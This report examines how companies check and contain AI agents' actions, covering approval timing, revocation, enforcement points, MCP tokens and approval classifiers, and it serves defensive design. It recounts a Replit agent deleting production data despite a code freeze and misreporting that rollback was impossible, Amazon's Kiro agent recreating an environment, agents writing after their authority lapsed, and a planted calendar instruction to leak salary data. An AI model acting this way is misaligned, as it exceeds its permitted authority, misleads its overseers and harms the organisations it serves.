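If an agent issues five mistaken refunds a minute, and it takes 40 minutes to notice the problem and another 20 to stop the agent, there are 300 refunds to recover. Better monitoring reduces the time to notice, $d$, but not the time to stop the agent, $s$.

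### Incidents in which the access was valid

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was nine days into building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeated it many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent still ran destructive commands against the live database. By SaaStr's account, it deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

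Neither SaaStr nor Fortune (2025) gives a time for the deletion or its discovery. Posts reproduced by LatestLY show that by 18 July Lemkin knew about the deletion and had recovered the data. He had nearly given up because the agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, calls it lucky that Lemkin ignored this advice. A recovery plan, like a log, is unreliable if it depends on the agent's description of the damage.

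The missing check was a boundary between development and production, which shared one database. The code freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production, along with better rollback. Replit's documentation now describes one database for the published application and another for the agent's sessions. Better rollback makes damage easier to repair, but only the separation prevents the agent from reaching live data by default.

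The facts are less settled in a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people told the Financial Times that a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro's changes usually need two people's approval, but the agent had inherited wider permissions from its operator.

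Amazon disputes this account. It blames a misconfigured role and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

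The two accounts disagree about the cause, but both describe access that was broader than it should have been. In the Financial Times' account, the missing check was two-person approval, which was part of the usual procedure, but this action could go ahead without it. Neither side says how long it took to notice the problem. The service was restored, so the lasting loss was some hours of availability. A company might reasonably accept that risk for a spending dashboard in one region and rely on fixing problems afterward.

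A third case is weaker evidence about agents. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amazon's retail site had suffered four high-severity incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't reach checkout, account information or prices. Restoring the site couldn't undo that disruption. Citing the Financial Times, Fortune also said that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was a user error that Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. By Amazon's account, the missing control was a limit on how far one mistake could spread.

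None of these accounts gives the time from the harmful action to its detection. They can't show whether faster detection would have been enough.

### The precedent in automated trading

Stock trading faced this problem earlier, and its regulator published the timings. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to stop certain orders before they enter the market, including those that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, have erroneous prices or sizes, or are apparent duplicates.

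The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure at a broker that lacked adequate controls of this kind. In July 2012, a Knight technician did not copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that switched the function back on. An earlier change had disconnected the function from the counter that tracked when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

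On 1 August, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with billions of dollars in stock positions it hadn't meant to take, and lost over $460 million. The trades also moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so other investors got better or worse prices than they would have.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not block new orders. It also showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the relevant limits and fell behind when volumes were high. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Staff also did not act on 97 automated emails that had pointed to the faulty function before the market opened, and they generally didn't read emails of that type.

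Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this activated the old function on those servers too and made things worse.

Knight had checks for erroneous orders, but they ran before orders reached the faulty servers. The SEC suggests a simple control that was missing after the servers, comparing the orders that left the system with those that had entered it. This comparison doesn't require understanding anyone's intentions. Agents likewise need a check after the last component that can introduce an error, because the software that carries out a payment can get it wrong even when the model's request was correct.

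The precedent also shows the limits of requiring prior checks. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year, and the firm's own review had found it compliant. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data to generate quotes, and it had fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. The SEC thought that having a second person check the installation could have averted the August losses, so the best safeguard might have been a check made days before any trade. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

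### When the approval is older than the action

A check made before the effect can still be too early. An agent may read an approval, prepare the work and act an hour later. By then a manager may have withdrawn the approval, or someone may have changed the record it concerned. Freezing the request, as Silverlock proposes, keeps the action the same, but the permission for it can still lapse.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five of them, an approval still counted after something it depended on had changed. In one of those, a user approved a script and the product ran it after someone had rewritten its contents. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command in a different directory. Thirteen of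 the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the set doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

His remedy is commit-time authorisation. The system checks authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the change permanent, so nothing can alter between the check and the effect. The action needs a justification whose parts are all valid at that moment:

- The approval is still live.
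- The facts it relied on are still current.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The request matches the action that the approval covers.
- Nobody has cancelled this route to the action.

All of these must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but later withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still live. A system that checks each part separately finds a live approval from the first justification and a current version from the second, and allows the change, although no live approval covers version 8. If $J$ stands for a justification and $s$ for one of its required parts, the rule is

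$$\exists J\;\forall s:\ s \text{ is valid in } J$$

and the faulty check is

$$\forall s\;\exists J:\ s \text{ is valid in } J$$

Often one service stores the approvals and another stores the records, so a local write can't keep both from changing while it runs. In that case, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation for the exact action. The service that stores the records uses up the reservation as it writes the change, provided the reservation hasn't expired.

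Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice on their own that they had lost authority. Five models worked through 18 tasks, each run with two different changes to the approval or the conditions behind it. The prompt permitted a write only while the approval and those conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised effect.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
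|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the runs. Without a signal, the agents could discover only 14 of the 36 changes through their ordinary tools, and the four models with complete results still went wrong in 8 to 13 of those 14. A notice nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. A status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs.

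Notifying an agent that its authority has lapsed can't help if the model has no turn between the lapse and the execution. This was the case in tests with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. Without a commit-time check, the framework carried out all 28 unauthorised writes. The check refused all 28.

Commit-time checks allowed no unauthorised effects in the task experiment either, but this was true by construction, since the control and the scoring applied the same rule. The drawbacks are more informative. Each model had 42 refused or changed cases in which there was a permitted way to finish, but found it in only 9 to 30. Some refusals were also unnecessary in practice, because approvals applied to a whole version of a record, so a change to a field that the agent never read could invalidate them. When 16 workers tried to update the same record at once, one succeeded and the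 other 15 had to start again. The checks added an average delay of under a millisecond.

A less blunt method cancels only the part of an approval that a change affects. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which permissions depend on which facts. If a user changes the travel date for passenger B, the system discards the flight it had selected for B but keeps the approval for passenger A. If B's new fare is $120 and the user's limit is $100, the system asks only about that limit, then checks the action again before executing it. In the paper's tests with three models on airline and retail tasks, agents acted more safely than with existing guards and still completed their tasks well. But developers have to write down the dependencies for each kind of task, so this method requires the same rule-writing as other fixed limits.

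### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Detection and repair depend on someone being able to halt the agent once they notice a problem. But ending the agent's process may leave its tokens usable, because many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it.

Suppose someone notices at two in the morning that the invoice agent has gone wrong. It has already submitted 40 payments for the bank to execute at six, and it has passed a token to a second agent. Ending the first agent's process doesn't cancel the payments or revoke the token. If the company revokes the token and the revocation reaches the services, the second agent can't make new calls. The bank will still execute the 40 payments because it accepted them while the authority was valid, so someone also has to cancel the batch.

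OpenAI therefore wants a suspension to stop the issue of new credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to other services. A broker that holds the agent's credentials can prevent new access, but responders must still find the session tokens that remain valid, then check that work passed to other agents has stopped.

Commit-time authorisation closes part of this gap. If the payment system checked authority again at six, withdrawing the approval at two would stop the batch. One of the OpenClaw advisories describes the opposite, a queued action that ran even though the policy had become stricter while it waited. But a reservation may stay valid until it expires, even if the approval has been withdrawn. Its lifetime should therefore be short, but long enough for the reservation to be used. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, where 16 workers shared a single client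 program, almost nothing finished within a 100-millisecond limit.

Stopping can also cause damage, for instance by leaving a data migration half done. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and tried to repair it while it was still trading. OpenAI recommends that companies rehearse their response before giving agents broad autonomy, and restrict automated responses to limited containment steps that people have approved in advance.

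### When the decision service is down

Checking an action before it runs adds a service that can fail. When that service fails, the enforcement point has to either refuse every action that needs a decision (failing closed) or allow them all (failing open).

Failing closed makes the agent only as reliable as the decision service. If that service is available 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for nearly nine hours a year. If an action depends on two such services that fail independently, at least one of them is down for about seventeen and a half hours a year. During that time, invoices go unpaid, customers wait for refunds, and a task interrupted after three of its five steps may leave records inconsistent. Santos-Grueiro's design fails closed, since missing evidence can abort the action, but he did not test an outage of the approval service.

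Failing open, as Policy-Guard does, keeps the work going but removes the check, possibly when nobody is watching. A company whose controls fail open checks irreversible actions beforehand only when everything is working.

When the decision service is down, a company can let some actions continue and hold others. An agent could go on drafting replies and proposing code while payments wait in a queue. Stored decisions can cover short interruptions, if the company accepts that they may be out of date. Refusing an action can sometimes be dangerous, for example when an agent needs to block an intruder or restart a failed system. For those cases the company needs an emergency route that doesn't depend on the decision service, with a person responsible for using it.

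### Which actions need a prior check

Repairing mistakes afterward can replace preventing them if the earlier state is saved where the agent can't reach it, someone restores that state before anyone else relies on the mistake, and the number of mistakes stays manageable. Few consequential actions meet all three conditions.

| Action | Check before the effect? | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft or an unreleased file under version control | No | Continue and log |
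| Delete a single record with a tested backup | Usually not | Continue, up to a set number |
| Delete in bulk, or delete backups | Yes | Wait |
| Change production settings or a supplier's bank details | Yes, unless a person reviews the change before it takes effect | Wait, except for planned emergency fixes |
| Pay money or agree to a contract | Yes | Wait |
| Send confidential data outside the company | Yes | Wait |

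Many of these checks can be simple. Replit's separate database prevents a whole class of deletions without any need to evaluate each one, and a cap like the support agent's daily refund limit limits the damage from repeated small mistakes. A delay can also give a slower check time to run before the effect. If a mail system holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, the company can withdraw a mistaken one. This helps only if something examines the messages during those ten minutes, and it doesn't suit a live chat, where a customer is waiting.

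Reading is harder to place in the table. Agents read constantly and most reads are harmless, so carefully checking every one would use a lot of resources. The check can come after the read only if every permitted route for data to leave the company has its own check. Otherwise, the company has to limit what the agent may read.

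## Can any enforcement point see every action?

An agent's work rarely passes through a single place, so a company that relies on checks at every exit point has to identify all of those points. A request may start in a chat window, go through a gateway, use a program on an employee's laptop and finish inside software that another company runs. A control in any of these places can stop only the actions that pass through it, and can evaluate them using only the information it receives.

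Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for a control and find a recurring trade-off. A control close to the model has plenty of information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the data is hard to bypass but has little information about the reason for a call. The table shows how this trade-off usually applies to five enforcement points that most companies have. Passing on more information would improve several entries.

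| Place | Arguments | User | Task | Destination | What it misses | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the user's text | As named in the call | Side effects inside a tool, and calls by software outside the harness | The company, or the vendor of a purchased agent |
| MCP or API gateway | Yes | If the token names them | Only if the harness passes it on | As named in the call | Calls that go round the gateway | The company's platform team or a cloud provider |
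| User's device | Commands and local files | The person logged in | No | Partly | Agents that run on servers | The IT department |
| Network exit | Only if the company decrypts the traffic | Rarely | No | The network address | Actions inside one cloud service | The network team or its supplier |
| Target application | Yes | Often only the agent's account | No | Within that application | What the agent read elsewhere | The software vendor, with settings the customer chooses |

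The harness has the most information, but it can't stop a call that other software makes. The target application has little information about the task, but an agent can't change a record there without going through it.

Controls at the network exit can miss a data leak. If an agent shares a confidential document with an outsider by changing a setting in the document store, the only traffic through the exit may be a short encrypted request to a familiar address, because the outsider downloads the file directly from the store.

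### One request through four systems

Suppose an account manager types, "Email Northgate a summary of the price changes we agreed." The agent finds the agreement in the document store, asks a second agent to look up the contact in the customer database, and sends the message. The setup below is invented, but each part is common.

| Step | Identity the system receives | Who asked | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
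| Chat request | The account manager's login | Recorded | Recorded, as text |
| Search the document store | A token issued for the account manager | Recorded | **Lost here:** the token permits reading files for any reason |
| Look up the contact in the customer database | The second agent's service account | **Lost here** | Missing |
| Send the message | The agent's mailbox | Missing | Missing, along with the source of the text |

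The first tool call doesn't include the account manager's purpose, and their identity is lost when the second agent uses its own account. At the last step, the mail system can check the recipient and scan the text, but it can't determine whether the account manager wanted the message sent or a sentence planted in the agreement prompted it.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that have valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate. Even if the harness logged the whole conversation, an investigator still has to match that log to the database's. The two logs may use different formats and clocks, and one may have expired.

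### The principal hierarchy

To describe where authority should come from, Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in an agent's work into five layers, numbered from zero:

- Layer 0 is the person whose request or data starts the work, here the account manager.
- Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools and sets policy.
- Layer 2 is the main agent, which plans the task and hands out parts of it.
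- Layer 3 contains the agents it calls on, such as the one that looks up the contact.
- Layer 4 contains the tools and systems that carry out the actions.

The person's request and the operator's policy both limit the main agent. The account manager may ask for something that the company prohibits, and the company may offer tools that this employee isn't allowed to use. From there on, authority should only shrink. If $S_k$ is the authority that remains after the $k$-th hand-over, then

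$$S_{k+1} \subseteq S_k$$

The second agent in the example needs to read one customer's contact details. If its service account can read and edit every customer, authority has grown at the hand-over, even though each login was valid.

The document store in layer 4 both carries out requests and supplies text that the agent reads. An instruction planted in that text enters at the bottom of the hierarchy, but an agent that obeys it acts with authority from the top. The layers show only who holds authority, not how the network is laid out, and in practice delegation can branch and merge.

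Several techniques can preserve the chain of delegation. Token exchange, an OAuth extension, can record who is acting for whom. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, add structured details about a particular transaction. Macaroons are tokens that a holder can restrict further, so the main agent could pass on a token that works for only one customer record and expires after five minutes. Some newer proposals have every agent sign its hand-over, which creates the permission and the record together.

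All of these depend on the receiving system being able to interpret the restrictions, and there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing a task. Even with better cryptography, a signature can prove only that the account manager's key authorised a task, not that the account manager intended the particular email that resulted.

Delegation to another company's agent is even harder to trace. Surapani and colleagues consider two organisations that share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log store. Each can verify its immediate partner, but neither can trace the whole chain, and a revocation in one doesn't reach the other. They constructed this case themselves because they found no documented implementation.

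### How the position changes one decision

The same review describes a constructed attack on a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, but one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to read the salary from the HR system and then to send the email. The task allows only reading the calendar, so a control with all the relevant information blocks both calls.

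Surapani and colleagues then ask what would happen to the email if the control sat elsewhere:

- A guard beside the model can inspect the proposed recipient and block the call. It can't link the email to the invitation unless it also receives a record of earlier steps, and a second agent could call the mail tool without passing through it.
- A wrapper around the mail tool can enforce a rule against outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this email from one that the user requested.
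- A gateway in front of the mail service receives a valid token and an outside address. Without information about the chain of authority, it must either refuse all outside emails or let this one through.
- A guard in the software that coordinates the agents can refuse for the right reason, provided it has the record of where the content came from.
- A check in the mail service can stop a call that bypassed the coordinating software, though it has less information about why the call is wrong.

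They conclude that no single enforcement point provides both the information and the boundary. They reasoned about a design and did not test software, but the argument is easy to follow and probably right for the systems described.

The conclusion depends on what information each call carries as well as on where the check is made. If the token allowed the agent only to read this week's calendar, the gateway could refuse the email without any record of the invitation. That limit would no longer be enough if the user had asked the agent to summarise the meetings and email the summary to a client, because sending an email would then be part of the task. To stop the salary being sent out, the control would need a fixed recipient or a record of where the content came from.

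### What MCP standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a shared format for finding and calling tools, as well as rules for access tokens. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the token rules but makes authorisation optional, as did the November 2025 revision, so a server can follow the protocol without requiring a token.

For servers that do use these rules over the web, the specification requires the client to name the intended server when it requests a token and to send the token with every request. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a token for the document store can't also open the customer database. A server that calls another service therefore needs a new token for that call. MCP doesn't define how the second token should carry the user's identity or the task, so the link to either can be lost at that point even if everybody follows the rules.

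The current specification also describes what should happen when an agent needs more access. Suppose a client has permission to read files and tries to write one. The server should refuse and name the missing permission. The client should then request a token that combines its earlier permissions with the new ones:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{required}}$$

Surapani and colleagues welcome this because the agent can start with little access and ask for more only when an operation requires it. But the permissions accumulate, whereas Silverlock would never widen a task's authority and would sometimes reduce it after a sensitive read. A permission such as `files:write` also doesn't specify the file or the purpose. The authorisation server can still decline the larger request or ask the user, but the specification doesn't cover how it decides.

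Microsoft argues, in a post current as of April 2026, that MCP has no built-in point that evaluates policy before a call. A server that uses MCP's optional rules does check the token and its permissions, but MCP has no standard place for a company to decide whether a particular agent may make a call with particular arguments at that moment.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that sits between the MCP client and its servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, checks each call against written rules, which can be in Cedar, and inspects the server's response before passing it to the agent. Its log links each entry to the previous one to make tampering detectable. The toolkit was still in public preview in April, and Microsoft warned that its features might change.

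To show why such a layer is needed, Microsoft tested agents whose only safeguard was safety instructions in their prompts. Across 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, the violation rate was 26.67 per cent. This is a reason not to rely on prompts for safety. But Microsoft developed the toolkit and ran the test internally, and its post gives no matching figure with the toolkit in place, so the test doesn't show how much the toolkit helps.

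The toolkit sits between client and server, so it also can't check connections that bypass it. Microsoft rates the toolkit's protection against "shadow" servers, which are unregistered tool servers that enter an agent's environment, as only partial.

### Agents on laptops

Some MCP servers run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the client over standard input and output (STDIO). Under the specification, these servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of following its token rules. In practice, the credential is often a key stored in a settings file or variable on that machine.

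A coding agent's call to a local database tool doesn't have to pass through the company's gateway. If the tool then contacts the database with the developer's key, the database may receive no sign that an agent is involved. At the network exit, the connection may look like ordinary traffic because developers use the same destination all day.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for an unregistered, ungoverned agent, script or automation that can call tools. Such agents often run on an employee's own permissions or a shared key, so the systems they reach can't attribute their actions. Banning them may not work well, because burdensome registration encourages people to build agents in secret. The review instead suggests easy registration and a simple way to get narrow credentials, so that the approved route is the easier one.

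Controls on the device can help by blocking unapproved programs or limiting which files a program may open. Valente and Zalewski say device signals, such as browser state and local file activity, need processing first and are typically useful only in limited cases, for example after an access. That affects systems that judge whether behaviour looks suspicious, but a rule that blocks an unapproved program doesn't depend on such processing.

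### Agents inside purchased software

When an agent comes with a sales or finance application, the vendor runs the harness. If the same vendor also stores the data, the agent's calls may never pass through the customer's gateway, devices or network. In that case, the customer has only the settings and logs the vendor provides.

In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) point out that agents from Salesforce, SAP, Oracle and Workday differ in the monitoring data they provide, the limits they enforce and how much damage they can cause. Both authors work for PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on controls for AI agents.

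A cloud platform on which customers build their own agents offers more control but can have a similar gap. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, where every call passes through Amazon's permission system, and rated this as substantial enforcement. But the agent acts under a service role that contains no information about the user, and a helper agent runs on permissions granted to that role instead of a subset of the user's authority.

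Google's Beyond Zero would apply the same decision to a resource whether someone reaches it through a web page, an API or MCP. Google can build this into its own applications, but other companies buy most of theirs. According to InfoQ (2026), software vendors would need to expose authorisation for individual actions, and standards would have to mature, before customers could adopt the model. Valente and Zalewski also call for the industry to collaborate and develop standards.

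In the most complete arrangement, the vendor's application would pause before each action, send details of the user, operation and record to the customer's decision point, and follow its decision. The customer could then apply one policy across all its software. Vendors have reason to hesitate, because this would make their products slower and dependent on thousands of decision services they don't run. A vendor could instead evaluate rules that customers upload. That would be faster, but the rules couldn't use facts the vendor doesn't have, such as which invoices a manager approved this morning.

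### Financial controls between platforms

Acciarri and Sullivan illustrate the gap with a technology company whose agents work across four applications. When a deal closes in Salesforce, an Oracle agent records the revenue, an SAP agent buys third-party services to fulfil the contract, and a Workday agent updates commissions. No agent has conflicting access within its own application, and every access review passes.

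After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the company paid more in commission than it earned after third-party costs. The company had booked revenue before those costs were fully visible, and the same transactions had triggered the commissions. Separation-of-duties checks missed the problem because each covered only one application. Only a manual analysis of margins revealed the pattern.

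Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company or say whether the case is real. The case is also less clearly a failure of separation of duties than they suggest. If the commission plan rewards revenue and ignores costs, careful employees could produce the same loss. The agents contributed by running the steps without anyone reviewing the economics of the whole deal.

The case shows why a better check inside one application may not be enough. To hold the commission, Workday would need a cost from SAP that might not exist yet. The company would have to give each deal an identifier that all four systems share, and then decide to hold commissions until the costs are recorded. Neither step requires a model's judgment, but someone has to be responsible for the rule, and in many companies no team is responsible for rules that span applications.

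Acciarri and Sullivan recommend an inventory of all agents, shared identifiers and central logs, separation-of-duties checks across the whole transaction, and continuous monitoring. They would also treat the software that passes work between agents as a critical financial system, with its own change controls and audits. Most of these measures would help a company find a bad pattern sooner, but would not block the payment that completes it. Any company would benefit from one of their tests, which is to pick an agent's transaction at random and try to reconstruct it from the first request to the final entry in the accounts.

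### How many companies can trace an agent's actions

Only 28 per cent of organisations can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments, according to a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, which sells identity software. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, give no sample size, and Strata benefits from a low figure.

They add that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing from about three-quarters of deployments. This overstates the result, because the survey counts organisations, not deployments, and "across all environments" is a demanding standard. A company that can trace every action in its finance system but not on its developers' laptops would fall outside the 28 per cent.

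The survey also doesn't measure how many firms can enforce limits on their agents, since a firm may be able to trace an action without being able to stop it. Adkins and Ramamoorthy say only that industry-wide adoption of continuous authorisation is "in its early stages".

### Identity standards still in draft

Shared standards could repair some of these breaks by giving applications from different vendors a common way to identify an agent and the person behind it. Some of these standards are finished, but most of those written for agents are not. The table gives their status on 16 August 2026, as Surapani and colleagues report it.

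| Document | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests | Delegated access, a record of who acts for whom, and structured details of a request | Published standards |
| OAuth 2.1 | The basis of MCP's authorisation rules | Working-group draft |
| MCP authorisation | Tokens between a client and one server | Project specification, revised in July 2026 |
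| SPIFFE | Identities for running programs | Stable community specification |
| WIMSE | A way to carry a program's authorisation context between systems | Working-group drafts |
| AIMS | Agent authentication, delegation and audit | Individual draft that no working group has adopted |

The AIMS draft covers more of the problem than any other document in the table. But it is an individual draft, which is only a proposal, so a company that builds on it may have to rebuild later.

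The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) requests comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its questions include how to set least privilege when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable, how an agent could convey the intent of an action, and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's. The intent and the link to a person are also missing by the time the chat request becomes an outgoing email.

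The project would concentrate on agents inside companies and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Its final product would be a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, which is a different thing from a new standard. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, who was one of its authors. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the institute has published a summary of the comments and continues to take feedback, but a project description is still to come. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the page uses for AI.)

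In a March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, said that people and agents expect fine-grained results from organisations' identity and access layers, which are still maturing.

### One gateway or checks in each application

AWS argues that a central gateway avoids scattering rules across many services. Without one, a company with 40 applications would have to express the same rule in 40 sets of settings, some of which won't support it. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* says that companies can route all agent traffic on Google Cloud through its Agent Gateway. That still leaves out laptops and other vendors' applications, and having the option doesn't guarantee that every agent's traffic goes through the gateway.

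Checks in the application are harder to bypass and can read the record's current state, which Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorisation requires. A gateway that approved the call a second earlier can't confirm by itself that the permission still holds. But the application usually has no information about the agent's task, and its vendor might not let customers add rules.

Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers, from a guard near the model to a final check in the service. This is sensible for a company with many agents and outside partners but would be excessive for a single agent with a fixed set of tools. For the simpler case, they recommend starting with identity and enforcement, then adding logs, and adding controls on delegation as the deployment grows.

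A company that uses both a gateway and application checks can have the gateway compare each call with the task, and have the application check the record and make the change. The company also has to stop agents from bypassing the gateway, which it can do by having the application accept their calls only with a credential that the gateway holds. For the invoice agent, this would mean that no payment key exists on any laptop or in the harness, and that the payment system refuses any agent request that doesn't come through the gateway. This arrangement makes the gateway a more attractive target, and an outage there stops more work.

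This arrangement fails when an agent uses a browser where an employee is already logged in. The application receives the employee's session and may treat each click as the employee's own. Booth and colleagues want access systems that can distinguish agents from people. Until an application can do this, the company has to either restrict browser agents on the device or limit the employee's account to the authority it would give an agent.

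## Can the decision be accurate and fast enough?

A gateway that no payment can bypass may still refuse the wrong payments. Its value depends on how often it makes mistakes, what kind they are, and how long the agent waits for a decision. A single error rate is a poor measure, since a control that refuses everything never misses a violation.

### Three error measures

Let $A$ be the number of legitimate actions that a control allows, $F$ the number of false denials, $C$ the number of forbidden actions it correctly refuses, and $M$ the number of missed violations. Then

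$$\text{false denial rate} = \frac{F}{F+A}$$

$$\text{missed violation rate} = \frac{M}{M+C}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+F}$$

The false denial rate is the share of legitimate actions that the control stops, and the missed violation rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct. It depends on both the control and how often agents attempt forbidden actions, so the same control can have high precision in a test full of attacks and low precision in an ordinary office, where such attempts are rarer.

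### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, 100 of them forbidden. The control wrongly refuses 0.4 per cent of legitimate actions and catches 83 per cent of forbidden ones. Both rates match Anthropic's published results for its approval classifier, but the numbers of actions and violations are invented.

| | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 999,900 legitimate actions | About 4,000 | About 995,900 |
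| 100 forbidden actions | 83 | 17 |

Precision is 83 divided by 4,083, or about 2 per cent. The control decides correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, yet 49 out of 50 refusals are mistakes, because legitimate actions outnumber forbidden ones by nearly 10,000 to one. If $p$ is the share of actions that are forbidden, $c$ the share of those that the control catches, and $f$ the false denial rate, then

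$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

If one action in 100 were forbidden, about 68 per cent of the same control's refusals would be correct. If only 100 actions in a million were forbidden, the false denial rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000 for half the refusals to be correct.

For someone waiting for an agent to finish, the false denial rate matters more than precision. If a task takes 50 legitimate actions and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false denial is

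$$1 - 0.996^{50} \approx 18\%$$

Nearly one task in five is therefore interrupted. In practice, errors cluster, so some agents hit the same refusal repeatedly while others hit none.

Low precision mainly burdens the people who review the refusals. At one minute each, reviewing 4,083 refusals a day would take 68 hours, and the reviewers would probably start dismissing them unread. If nobody has to review them and the agents can usually find another way to finish their tasks, 2 per cent precision may be tolerable.

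### Anthropic's approval classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model makes the decisions a person would otherwise make at a permission prompt. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without it, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Anthropic built it in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is tuned to refuse when in doubt. If the first stage says no, the second reviews the same material and reasons through it before deciding.

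The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

| What Anthropic measured | Cases | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials on employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
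| Missed violations among real "overeager" actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed violations among generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised, as with the subscription renewal. The 17 per cent is the most relevant figure for a company but the least certain. With 52 cases, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include violations that nobody noticed. The 0.4 per cent comes from Anthropic's own staff and could be quite different for agents in a finance department.

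In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,053 testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in a study, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than most overeager actions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the two groups of users may partly explain the gap.

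The August post gives no new false denial rate. The closest figure comes from a team at Gusto, a payroll company whose engineers use auto mode. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the team reports that roughly 10 per cent of its sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But with a false denial rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 checked actions would have about a 10 per cent chance of a denial even if the agent did nothing wrong. Someone would have to check how many of the denials were correct to support Anthropic's reading.

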